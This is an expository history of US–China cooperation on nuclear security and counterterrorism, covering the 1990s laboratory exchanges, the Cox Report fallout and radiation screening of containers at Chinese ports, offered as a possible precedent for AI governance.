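# US–China nuclear security cooperation against terrorism as a precedent for AI

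## Nuclear terrorism and the basis for US–China cooperation after 2001

Nuclear terrorism is the use of nuclear or other radioactive material as a weapon by a person or group not acting for a government. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States and China worked together for more than a decade to prevent it. They screened containers for radiation at Chinese ports, secured radioactive sources before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, removed weapons-usable fuel from Chinese-built research reactors, and built a training center near Beijing that opened in March 2016. During the same years they quarreled over Taiwan, espionage and China's growing military power. By 2026 their official cooperation had largely stopped.

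This history raises the questions of what kept the work going through years of rivalry and whether it offers any guidance for artificial intelligence. Both governments have reason to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and criminals, as they had with uranium. But the same methods might not work for AI, because only a few installations in the world can enrich uranium, while anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them at almost no cost.

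### Security, safety, safeguards and arms control

Nuclear security means stopping adversaries from stealing, sabotaging or smuggling nuclear and other radioactive material. Its tools are guards, locks, alarms, background checks and detectors at borders. Nuclear safety deals with accidents, such as a burst pipe or an operator's mistake. A reactor with an excellent safety record can still be vulnerable to fuel theft by its own staff.

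Safeguards are the inspections and measurements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a government is not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. Arms control limits the arsenals that governments already have.

In practice the tools overlap. An accurate inventory helps an IAEA inspector test a government's declarations and helps a plant manager notice that a worker has been taking material home. Specialists call the combination of guarding, tracking and measuring "material protection, control and accounting," and it was a main part of the US–China work from the start.

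Security work was politically easier than arms control because it required neither government to give up a weapon. It also had intelligence value. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of the cooperation. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that he wanted to revive laboratory visits partly because they would give each country some insight into the other's nuclear program. Outsiders who help secure a site also learn about it, which influenced which sites either government would open.

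### Nuclear explosives and radiological devices

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% uranium-235, and most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. The 20% threshold is a convention, but it has a physical basis, because a nuclear explosive needs more material at lower enrichment, and below about 20% the quantities become impractical. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* notes that the trade agreement President Obama sent to Congress in 2015 used the same threshold, allowing enrichment only to levels below 20%.

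Someone who stole LEU would therefore still need an enrichment plant, a large industrial project that no terrorist group has come close to building. Stealing HEU removes that obstacle, but a group would still have to gather enough of it and build a working device. Experts disagree about how likely any group is to succeed, but they agree far more widely that denying access to the material is the most dependable barrier.

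A radiological device, or "dirty bomb," scatters radioactive material, typically with ordinary explosives, and involves no chain reaction. It would probably kill few people beyond those killed by the blast. The harm would come from contamination, evacuation, fear and cleanup costs. The ingredients are much easier to find than HEU, because hospitals, factories and research institutes use strong radioactive sources every day, often with only modest security.

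The joint projects addressed the dangers of both nuclear weapons and "dirty bombs." Reactor conversion removed highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the work before the Olympics dealt mainly with radioactive sources. Port detectors were meant to catch both kinds of material. NNSA's *U.S. and the People's Republic of China Sign Agreement to Detect Illicit* (2007) presented them as a defense against smuggled material for either type of weapon.

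### The agencies

The Department of Energy, which owns the US nuclear weapons laboratories, did most of the work on the American side. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created in 1999 to maintain the US stockpile and run nonproliferation programs abroad. The NNSA drew weapons experts from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, and other experts from laboratories such as Oak Ridge and Argonne. The laboratories had limited freedom to act. In the 1990s, a group of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council and other offices vetted their contacts with China. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, separately kept in contact with Chinese regulators about reactor safety.

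The NNSA's main counterpart was the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA), which belongs to the part of the Chinese government that supervises the defense industry, although its name sounds purely civilian. In 2004 it was under a commission for defense science and technology, and since 2008 it has been under that commission's successor, within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Much of the technical work went to the China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE), which the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation helps to run. CIAE had contributed to the Chinese bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, but its president told Hecker in 1994 that the institute had done no weapons research since 1970.

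The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) develops China's nuclear weapons. Hecker places it under the armaments department of the People's Liberation Army. CAEP was a partner in US–China cooperation in the 1990s but mostly stayed out of official projects afterwards.

Other Chinese bodies joined for particular subjects. Arian Pregenzer, a scientist at Sandia, lists them in Pregenzer (2011), *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*. The State Environmental Protection Agency joined CAEA and CIAE on radioactive sources. The General Administration of Customs and the agency for quality inspection and quarantine worked on the ports. Because the work was spread across several partners, projects at reactors, hospitals and harbors could go ahead when the weapons academy dropped out.

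### The 1998 agreement

The legal framework for cooperation predated the concern about terrorism. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998), a fact sheet from President Clinton's visit to Beijing that June, gives the new agreement on nuclear technologies one sentence, under energy and environment. The agreement itself, *Agreement Between the Department of Energy of the United States of America* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1998), was made with China's State Development Planning Commission and covers "Cooperation Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Technologies." Officials called it the PUNT agreement. The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) later explained that the planning commission signed the agreement but CAEA carried out the activities.

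Most of the agreement concerns power reactors. One item in its list of subjects covers export controls, material protection and accounting, physical security, and safeguards technology. Another mentions reduced-enrichment fuels for research reactors. Terrorism does not appear in the text.

Its terms were light:

- A joint committee, with one vote for each side, approves proposals and meets alternately in the two countries.
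- Each joint project needs its own written arrangement, covering scope, cost and schedule.
- Each side pays its own costs unless the two agree otherwise, and only if funds are available.
- Specialists may make short visits to civil nuclear facilities, with the host's written consent each time.
- The agreement lasts five years and renews automatically for further five-year terms, unless one side gives notice at least six months before a term ends.

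The last provision meant that no official had to defend a renewal when relations were bad. But such light terms also obliged nobody to do anything. Within a year of the signing, the laboratory exchanges had ended because of the Cox Report, in which a US House committee accused China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets. *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Peterson, Therios and colleagues, 2015), written by officials and scientists from both countries, says that government-to-government work on safeguards and security under the agreement began only in 2004.

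A separate agreement between the two governments, signed in July 1985, set the rules for trade in reactors and fuel, and the 1998 text was subject to it. The 30-year agreement that Obama sent to Congress in 2015 replaced the 1985 agreement later that year. In 2018, the US government heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, according to Yanliang Pan in *The Foreign Service Journal*.

### From the spring of 2001 to January 2004

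Relations were poor in early 2001. George W. Bush had called China a strategic competitor during his campaign. On April 1, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Later that month, Bush approved a large arms sale to Taiwan and said the United States would do whatever it took to help the island defend itself. Even so, some nuclear contact continued, and a US nuclear regulatory commissioner visited China that spring to discuss civil nuclear power.

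The September 11 attacks gave Washington a more urgent enemy. President Jiang Zemin sent condolences at once, and he and Bush first met that October in Shanghai. In September 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell called relations the best since President Nixon's first visit. Premier Wen Jiabao visited the White House that December.

A common fear of nuclear terrorism did not simply follow from the 2001 attacks. When Hecker raised the subject in 2004, his Chinese colleagues answered that it was not a problem in China, because they saw it as improbable and mainly foreign. He recalls that it took several visits and workshops before they accepted that China had to do more, and that the approaching Olympics made the argument more concrete. This is the recollection of one participant who favored cooperation, but it is consistent with the timing of events. More than two years passed between the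 attacks and the first new nuclear document, which came a month after Wen's visit. Better relations between top leaders seem to have made cooperation possible, and terrorism then gave both governments a purpose they could state in public.

That document was formally a statement of intent between the U.S. Department of Energy and CAEA, signed in Beijing on January 12, 2004, though it is often described as an agreement on countering nuclear terrorism. The department's database lists it as the *Statement of Intent Between the Department of Energy of the United States* and CAEA, with a title that refers first to the peaceful use of nuclear energy and then to nonproliferation. The description of its purpose mentions terrorism alongside the spread of weapons to other states.

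According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Abraham and Chairman of China Atomic Energy Authority Agree to Increase* (2004), the statement set up a process for the two agencies to work with each other and with the IAEA. They were to cooperate through training and information exchanges on export controls, safeguards, physical protection, nuclear emergency management and the security of radioactive sources. The announcement gave no budget, deadline or list of sites.

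Much of this agenda predated 2001. The 1998 agreement already covered export controls, safeguards and physical protection, and the clearest addition was radioactive sources. Research reactor fuel had been on the agenda even longer, since Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary signed a *Statement of Intent* on it with CAEA before she left office in January 1997. The fear of terrorism after 2001 created few new plans, but it gave existing ones a stronger reason and more political protection.

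Later documents emphasize terrorism. The *Joint Statement of Intent by the Department of Energy* (2005), a September 2005 statement by the U.S. department and two Chinese agencies, opens with terrorists' attempts to acquire nuclear and radiological weapons, then proposes closer monitoring of high-risk containers at major Chinese ports. At a workshop in Beijing in December 2007, the United States and China demonstrated emergency response methods to several other countries. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. and China Cooperate on Nuclear Emergency Response* (2007) describes the workshop as part of a global initiative against nuclear terrorism.

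Other work went on more quietly under the 1998 agreement. *An Overview of the Cooperative Effort*, a conference paper on the training of Chinese inspectors, describes two weeks in July 2009 when American and Chinese participants searched for planted deficiencies at a uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky and a laboratory in Tennessee. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the Chinese government, from January 2011, covered the training center and ruled out any exchange of classified information.

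The department's database now marks the 2004 statement as expired. It still lists the 2005 port statement as active, but this does not prove that work continues.

### Timeline, 1994–2026

Accounts differ on some dates. Hecker puts the 2005 demonstration in May, while Peterson and colleagues, who include officials of both agencies, put it in October.

| Date | Event | Main Chinese participant |
|---|---|---|
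| 1994 | Weapons scientists visit each other's laboratories | CAEP |
| 1996–1998 | Workshops on material protection, verification and export control | CAEP, CIAE |
| June 1998 | First joint demonstration of material protection technology, in Beijing | CIAE |
| June 1998 | Agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technologies | State Development Planning Commission |
| 1999 | Laboratory exchanges stop after the Cox Report | CAEP |
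| January 2004 | Statement of intent on nonproliferation, security and counterterrorism | CAEA |
| 2005 | Second joint demonstration, in Beijing | CAEA, CIAE |
| September 2005 | Statement of intent on radiation detection at ports | Customs, quality inspection agency |
| 2007 | Further arrangements on port detection | Customs |
| December 2007 | Emergency response workshop for several countries | CAEA |
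| 2008 | Security upgrades at sites near Olympic venues | Environmental protection agency, CAEA, CIAE |
| 2008–2010 | Training for inspectors of nuclear material | CAEA |
| January 2011 | Memorandum on the Beijing training center | CAEA |
| 2011 | Port detection projects under way at Shanghai and Hong Kong | Customs |
| 2014–2022 | Unofficial workshops on nuclear risk with Stanford University | CAEP's Beijing institute |
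| March 2016 | Beijing training center opens | CAEA |
| 2016–2018 | Research reactors in China, Ghana and Nigeria switch from HEU to LEU | CIAE |
| 2018 | United States restricts civil nuclear exports to China | None |
| By 2026 | Official cooperation has largely stopped | CAEA |

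## The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s and their collapse after the Cox Report

Before the United States and China worked together against nuclear terrorism, their weapons laboratories tried a more ambitious program. American scientists dealt directly with CAEP, the Chinese weapons academy, and some hoped to move on from guarding nuclear material to joint research and weapon safety. After the program collapsed in 1999, cooperation resumed only with different Chinese partners and on fewer subjects.

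### From private contacts to an authorized program

Much of the early contact went through Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had quiet ties to the Chinese weapons program. He visited Los Alamos with a scientific delegation in 1978 and arranged visits in both directions until 1994. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Hecker writes that only two of them were full-fledged weapons scientists and that the other three had links to American intelligence analysis, which the hosts knew when they let them in.

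In February 1994, Yang brought General Qian Shaojun and Hu Side, who soon became CAEP's director, to the three American weapons laboratories. Qian, a former commander of Lop Nur, ran the arms control office of China's defense science commission. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the Lop Nur tour, but the Department of Energy refused.

Hecker went to Beijing the next month. He had watched the Soviet collapse leave weapons material poorly guarded and wondered whether China faced a similar danger. He saw no such turmoil, but at CIAE he found security practices that were "lax or non-existent," which he attributed to isolation and a lack of expertise. Back in Washington, he gave Charles Curtis, the Under Secretary of Energy, a paper arguing for cooperation.

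That July Robert Einhorn, a State Department official responsible for nonproliferation, wrote to the Department of Energy asking it to set up exchanges between the weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Nancy Prindle, who managed Sandia's China projects, dates the program from Einhorn's letter. Hecker objects that the letter only formally approved what scientists had built over more than a decade. The two accounts are compatible, but they reflect different ideas of whom the program served. Prindle thought it existed to support US arms control policy, while Hecker wanted scientists to have room to follow their own interests, as they did in the parallel program with Russia.

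### Why Washington kept the program narrow

In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited CAEP's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan province. Their hosts proposed eight areas for joint work, including lasers and fusion, shock waves, and computational physics. Only one concerned proliferation and safeguards. That same week, unknown to the visitors, CAEP carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur.

The State Department kept to Einhorn's suggestion to start with arms control and nonproliferation and consider other topics case by case. Hecker calls the bureaucracy "stifling," but he also reports that officials worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese help to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The second worry gained some support in late 1995, when news broke that a Chinese firm had shipped 5,000 ring magnets, a part for enrichment centrifuges, to a Pakistani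 laboratory that worked on nuclear weapons. The Chinese government said it had not known of the sale. Wen Hsu, a Sandia analyst who took part in the exchanges, describes the case in *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (1999).

The program was small, with each American laboratory assigning two people to it. The interagency group in Washington approved every topic in advance, and counterintelligence staff took part at the laboratories. Each country covered its own costs, and Prindle stresses that no American money went to China, in contrast to the Russian program.

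The Chinese side had secrets to protect as well. In 1996, American scientists proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining explosions, which would have helped analysts tell such explosions apart from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's test program declined because the data might have revealed the yields of past tests. CAEP also declined, saying the work was outside its field.

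### The 1998 demonstration

Between January 1996 and August 1997, the laboratories held five workshops on subjects from test ban monitoring to export control. Eighteen CAEP scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing for the last one. According to Prindle, the US embassy regarded that workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

The main project was a week-long demonstration at CIAE, near Beijing, in June 1998. (Prindle, writing beforehand, expected it in July, but Hsu confirms June.) The two sides fitted out a vault-type room that held real nuclear material. China supplied the building, the material and instruments that could measure the material without opening or altering it. The Americans brought intrusion sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and inventory software.

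The purpose was to show Chinese officials and plant managers how these parts work as one system, in which sensors detect intruders and the inventory reveals theft by staff.

The demonstration proved that weapons scientists from both countries could build such a system together around real material, but it did not make any working Chinese plant more secure. That was meant to come next. By late 1998 the program's American organizers had identified a fuel fabrication plant in China where they could apply one of the techniques, though they never got to do it.

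### The Cox Report and the Wen Ho Lee case

In June 1998, the same month as the demonstration, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. The wider inquiry stemmed from a document that a Chinese "walk-in," or volunteer informant, had given the CIA in 1995. It contained information about the W-88, a compact warhead carried on American submarine missiles.

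The committee finished a classified report in January 1999 and released a public version on May 25. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the neutron bomb and every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on US ballistic missiles, and that security at the laboratories did not meet "even minimal standards." The House Armed Services Committee's *National Security Report* (1999) emphasized that the bipartisan committee was unanimous about the lax security. Two senior Energy Department officials had given Congress sharply conflicting assessments of the damage, however, and the committee relied heavily on the more alarming one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*.

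The exchanges ended before the public could read the Cox Report. In February 1999, Chinese agencies told the American organizers that work on test ban monitoring would have to wait for a better time. The Chinese agencies postponed visits, withdrew from a meeting at one of the US laboratories, and later canceled the rest. China therefore formally broke off the program, although American agencies and members of Congress were also discouraging contact by then.

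On March 6, the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, whom officials identified as Wen Ho Lee. That December prosecutors indicted Lee for moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but they never charged him with espionage. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. In 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. The newspaper's editors later acknowledged failings in their coverage. Hecker calls Lee's security violations "egregious" but maintains that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

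### What the reviews found

US intelligence agencies made their own assessment of the damage, and a panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it and agreed. The findings are often attributed to Jeremiah, but an interagency team wrote them. The CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), the public summary, confirms the central charge that China obtained classified information on US nuclear weapons by espionage. The team judged that this "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons, but it had seen no resulting change in China's deployed weapons.

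The team also listed other sources of China's progress: contacts with foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the press, declassified documents, and China's own work. It could not determine how much each had contributed, so it left open whether the laboratory exchanges were to blame.

In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), Jeremiah's panel also recommended a separate study of American contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. These contacts helped the United States deal with weapon safety, command and control, and proliferation, and the panel did not want concern about secrets to obscure their value. Hecker says the government, and Congress especially, ignored the advice.

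Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), a group at Stanford University, criticized the Cox Report much more harshly. In *The Cox Committee Report*, they argued that the committee had offered no evidence that secrets had passed through the exchanges. They also thought it extremely unlikely that China could field a new generation of warheads from stolen information without further nuclear tests. The group had a stake in the dispute, since one member handled Chinese affairs at Livermore and another had directed that laboratory. They conceded that the classified version of the Cox Report might contain evidence they had not seen. They also did not claim that the laboratories were secure, and noted that a presidential advisory board had found a "dismal record" of resistance to security measures at the Department of Energy.

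The intelligence assessment deserves more weight on whether China spied, because it was written with access to the classified evidence. The case against the exchange program is much weaker. The walk-in's document reached the CIA in 1995, and the first workshop took place in January 1996, so the leak that set off the inquiry came before the program's technical work. It could have come from the looser visits of earlier years or from another source. No one had settled the matter when the program ended, and similar suspicion could just as easily halt joint work on AI.

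### General Qian's two conditions

By late 2003, relations had improved enough for both sides to try to resume cooperation, and Linton Brooks, the head of the NNSA, wrote to Qian to propose it. In January 2004, Hecker met Hu Side in Beijing and learned that the letter had not satisfied Qian, who wanted a senior US official to state in writing that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial."

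Brooks favored resuming the exchanges and tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get such a letter approved. Other officials in the Bush administration would accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial," because after the Cox Report they did not believe that the United States could have gained anything. Brooks finally told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

Hu explained why Qian would not. The Chinese press had covered the Cox Report widely, and much of the public believed its claim that China's weapons scientists had depended on stolen American designs. Scientists who had been national heroes were ridiculed, and some felt that even their families doubted them. The sentence looked like a formality in Washington, but it would have helped restore their reputations in China.

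This account rests on Hecker, who advocated the exchanges and heard one side of the dispute from Brooks and the other from Hu. He makes mistakes elsewhere, such as naming three members of the Jeremiah panel who are not on the CIA's list. Other sources support his account of what happened before and after the dispute. Prindle describes the same authorization and close oversight in the 1990s. Pregenzer wrote in 2011 that cooperation on nuclear security had so far focused on civilian applications, and she proposed extending it to military ones.

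Even the right letter might not have restored the program, because the two sides wanted different things from it. Hu said that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. The academy's main job was maintaining warheads, and it was more interested in basic science, where it had the most to learn from the Americans, than in the work on security and terrorism that Washington was offering. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the laboratory exchanges, but his administration did not write the sentence either.

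### The move to civilian partners

CAEA and CIAE went ahead without the letter. In 2005 American specialists returned to CIAE for a second demonstration, which Brooks and the chairman of CAEA opened. The two sides evaluated the physical protection at two of the institute's facilities and built an outdoor field for testing sensors. The news site SpaceWar reported that the NNSA left behind nearly $6 million worth of equipment as a model for China to copy. Brooks called the relationship a partnership, in contrast to the assistance the United States had given Russia.

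The techniques were much the same as in 1998, but government agencies now ran the work openly, at civilian sites, and the Chinese participants had instructions not to call it "lab-to-lab." The security upgrades before the 2008 Olympics followed the same pattern. Because the weapons designers were mostly absent, critics in Washington had less to object to, and CAEP did not have to deal with a government that would not vouch for its past conduct.

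The arrangement left out the most important material, the military's stocks, which make up most of China's fissile material according to an article on the website China-US Focus. One estimate, published by the Carnegie Endowment, put the country's stocks at the end of 1994 at up to 4 metric tons of plutonium and 23 metric tons of HEU, enough for about 2,700 weapons. Hecker believes that better practices spread from CIAE to the military sites, but he acknowledges that the Americans do not know how much the military adopted, because they lost their direct connection to it in 1999.

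CAEP, meanwhile, kept working with Russia's weapons institutes. In a June 2020 letter to them, CAEP's president referred to their long-standing and continuing cooperation. Hecker reviewed Russian sources and found many joint scientific projects relevant to nuclear weapons but little about security or terrorism, the subjects the Americans had cared about most.

Proposals to reopen the American channel came to nothing. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang suggested starting with "less sensitive activities." Eleven years later Congress was still moving away from cooperation. The Washington Times (2025) reported that investigators from three committees had counted about 4,350 research papers, published in two years, that had Energy Department support and involved Chinese partners. CAEP was among the partners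 that worried the investigators most. Hecker found their report "alarmingly like the Cox Report."

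## Screening containers for nuclear material at Chinese ports

While American and Chinese weapons laboratories were not working together, the two governments found it easier to cooperate at seaports. The work there was mainly between customs services and did not expose either country's weapons program. As the world's largest exporter, China also had a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers about its cargo. Even so, the main project took six years to go from a signed memorandum to a working pilot, and American auditors doubted that China had fully joined it.

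Two American programs operated at Chinese ports. The Container Security Initiative (CSI), which US customs began in January 2002, uses shipping data to pick out suspicious containers before they sail to the United States. The NNSA's Megaports Initiative, begun in 2003, equipped foreign ports with radiation detectors so that local staff could check as many containers as possible, wherever they were going. The fullest public account of both is *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress.

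| | Container Security Initiative | Megaports Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| US agency | Customs and Border Protection | NNSA |
| Containers checked | Selected ones bound for the United States | As many as possible, to any destination |
| Role of US staff | Choose containers and request inspections | Supply equipment, train operators, then hand over |
| Who inspects | Local customs | Local customs |
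| Main equipment | X-ray or gamma-ray imaging | Radiation portal monitors |
| Ports in China | Hong Kong, Shanghai, Shenzhen | Yangshan, in Shanghai |

### American officers in Chinese harbors

Hong Kong, which has its own customs service, was the first Chinese port to join CSI. Its customs commissioner signed a declaration of principles in September 2002, and the program began operating there on May 12, 2003, according to *Remarks by Commissioner Robert C. Bonner* (2003), a speech by the head of US customs.

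At a meeting in Crawford, Texas, on October 25, 2002, Presidents Bush and Jiang agreed in principle that mainland China would join as well. In July 2003, the two countries' customs services signed a declaration covering Shanghai and Shenzhen. Marine Link (2003) reported that the United States would station small teams of officers at both ports. In April 2005, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2005) announced that Shanghai had become the 36th port in the program. Shenzhen joined later.

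The officers had narrow powers. They reviewed cargo manifests, identified high-risk containers and asked Chinese customs to examine them. U.S. Customs and Border Protection said in its announcement about Shenzhen that local customs officials would do the screening, working with the Americans.

The arrangement was reciprocal and allowed China to post its own officers at major American ports to check cargo bound for China, as Liang (2005), in *Terror threat spawns co-operation*, reported in the state newspaper *China Daily*. Eight years later, the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2013) still listed such postings as a topic the two sides intended to discuss, so China had apparently not made any. Other customs work had gone further by then. The same document records 200 joint checks in China under a supply-chain security plan.

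### Six years from memorandum to pilot

Megaports required more of China than CSI did, because it meant installing permanent equipment in the lanes of a busy port. The U.S. Department of Energy signed a memorandum with Chinese customs and the quality inspection agency in November 2005, after the statement of intent that September. Technical talks on the memorandum's 11 annexes ran from February 2006 to May 2007, according to *China, US start Megaports Initiative pilot project* (2011), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In June 2007 the NNSA announced that the parties had signed the detailed arrangements and that a pilot would begin within several months.

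By January 2009, the NNSA had finished installations at 19 ports outside China. Its web page from that month, *Megaports Initiative*, still listed China among the places where work was under way. Screening in China began on December 7, 2011.

One known complication was that China insisted on Chinese-made detectors, which the NNSA had to buy and certify. But the NNSA tested them in 2006, before the parties signed the detailed arrangements, so testing does not explain the four and a half years that followed. GAO did not give a reason for the delay in China, but it found that political disputes had stalled Megaports talks elsewhere. One government broke off negotiations for nine months after US forces killed one of its citizens in Iraq.

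The pilot site was Yangshan, Shanghai's deep-water port. It was the 40th port in the program and the first in China. The site opened with 18 sets of detection equipment and a control center. According to GAO, the NNSA had spent about $19.1 million on it by the end of 2011.

### From manifest to release

Suppose that a container of ceramic tiles is leaving Yangshan for California. GAO's description of the two programs, together with a later account of Chinese practice in Hou, Liu and Zhan, in *Development and Application of China Customs Radiation Detection Integrated System*, gives the following sequence:

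1. **Manifest check.** US officers review the shipping data for the container. If something looks wrong, they ask Chinese customs to take an X-ray or gamma-ray image of it or to open it. They pass over most containers at this stage.
2. **Portal monitor.** A truck carries the container between tall detector panels in an export lane. This happens whether or not the Americans flagged it.
3. **Alarm.** If the radiation reading is high enough, an alarm sounds. At this point nobody knows what material caused it.
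4. **Confirmation.** A Chinese customs officer compares the alarm with the declared cargo. Tiles are naturally slightly radioactive, so the officer may release the container here.
5. **Second inspection.** If doubt remains, officers use a handheld instrument to find the source inside the container and identify the radioactive isotope.
6. **Release or referral.** If the isotope fits the cargo, the container goes to the ship. If not, officers open it or call in another agency.

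Steps 1 and 2 are independent, so a container whose paperwork raises no suspicion still goes through the detectors if it leaves by an equipped lane.

### What the detectors measure

A portal monitor is passive, meaning that it only detects radiation coming out of the container. An imaging machine sends X-rays or gamma rays through the container to produce a picture of the contents.

Radioactive atoms often give off gamma rays, a penetrating form of light, when they decay. A few heavy materials, including plutonium, also give off neutrons. Portal monitors have separate detectors for each. When a lane is empty, the monitor measures the natural background from soil, concrete and cosmic rays. When a truck enters, the monitor sounds an alarm if the new count exceeds that background by more than a set amount.

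Very few ordinary goods emit neutrons, so neutron alarms are rarer and more worrying than gamma alarms. Gamma alarms are common and harder to interpret. A strong signal does not necessarily mean a dangerous source, because a patient just treated with a medical isotope can emit far more gamma radiation than some materials a terrorist would want.

Portal monitors have several weaknesses. Shielding can stop radiation before it reaches the detector, and harmless radioactive cargo can mask a smuggled source. A high natural background makes weak sources harder to notice. Smugglers can also choose a route without detectors. Imaging may reveal shielding as a dense object that does not belong in the cargo, which is one reason to have both kinds of equipment at the same port.

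### False alarms at Yangshan

Even a low alarm rate creates a lot of work at a port of Yangshan's size. China did not share its scanning data with the United States, so any estimate of Yangshan's alarms has to use a rate from elsewhere. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence FY 2016 Data Analysis Annual Report* (2017) compiled readings from 37 countries. Alarms sounded for about 1.57% of the vehicles and other traffic passing through monitors at seaports, compared with 0.08% at airports. The rate is higher at seaports because they handle bulk goods such as tiles, fertilizer and abrasives, which contain natural radioactive material.

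Yangshan exported almost 3.9 million loaded containers in the first ten months of 2011, according to Xinhua. That is about 12,800 a day. If each container passes a monitor separately and the average seaport rate applies:

12,800 containers × 1.57% ≈ 200 alarms a day

The true figure may well be lower. GAO estimated that 81% of Yangshan's container volume went through the detectors, which would reduce the total to about 160. (The 81% presumably refers to exports alone, since GAO reported that China scanned only exports.) Customs may also have counted each 40-foot container as two units.

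Nearly all of these would be false alarms in which the detectors correctly registered radiation from harmless cargo. Somebody would still have to deal with them. If a second inspection took 15 minutes, an assumption for illustration, 200 of them would take 50 hours of work every day.

Suppose that one container in a year held smuggled nuclear material and that the detectors caught it. At the same rates, Yangshan would have had more than 73,000 alarms that year, with only one caused by smuggled nuclear material. An officer who has traced thousands of alarms to tiles and fertilizer will reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. Any search for very rare misuse among many innocent cases has this difficulty, including a search for dangerous users of an AI model.

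GAO found that at one foreign port with about 200 alarms a day, customs officers sent only two or three containers a day for a second scan. At another, they had sent one of the 17 containers that set off alarms the previous day. They cleared the rest by comparing the alarms with the shipping documents. US ports must send every container that sets off an alarm for a second scan.

Checking the documents saves time, but it relies on information that a smuggler may have supplied. A senior official at a global port operator told GAO that it was "very easy" for exporters to lie about a container's contents. Operators can also make monitors less sensitive, but they may then miss weaker sources. However, Oak Ridge reports that careful adjustments have reduced innocent alarms at some sites while still meeting detection goals.

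### The 2012 audit and the NNSA's reply

GAO published its audit of Megaports in October 2012. By then, the NNSA had spent about $850 million and finished work at 42 of a planned 100 ports, and the Obama administration had proposed cutting the program's budget by 85%. White House budget staff argued that the most important ports already had detectors, that smugglers could shield material or avoid the detectors, and that the NNSA could not easily check how foreign governments used the equipment after the handover.

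GAO criticized how the NNSA judged the program's success, though it did not recommend closing the program. The NNSA counted the ports it had equipped and the ports where partners shared the cost. Neither number measured whether the detectors worked or were being used. GAO also found that the NNSA and CSI coordinated poorly. At two Caribbean ports, American customs officers whose equipment had broken were checking containers with radiation pagers designed for personal safety, although the NNSA had supplied suitable instruments to the same ports.

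GAO named China as one of the partners not fully taking part. The NNSA objected, and GAO answered its objections in the published report.

| GAO's criticism of China | The NNSA's reply | GAO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors at one port, although 12 Chinese ports were among the NNSA's top 100 priorities | The NNSA had discussed adding more ports | Much more remained to be done |
| Scanning of exports only | The two sides had agreed on a pilot with 17 export lanes | Most partners also scanned imports |
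| Insistence on Chinese detectors | The program required no particular brand, and local equipment was easier to sustain | The NNSA had to pay for testing, and its approval helped the Chinese manufacturer abroad |
| No sharing of scanning data | China had agreed to share information on seizures and detections | Without routine data, the NNSA could not be sure anyone was using the equipment |
| A contribution of only $256,000 | China had put $20 million into a customs training center | The center was not part of Megaports, and NNSA officials had little confidence in the figure |

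GAO's strongest point was that Oak Ridge could not analyze data from Yangshan. It used monthly readings from other countries to find broken monitors and unusual alarm rates, but China told the NNSA that Yangshan's data contained proprietary trade information. That worry is plausible for a large exporter, but without the data Washington had little evidence of what its money had achieved. The wider network had other gaps. As late as 2016, the NNSA did not routinely receive data from Russian-made monitors, which made up 56% of those it had helped install around the world.

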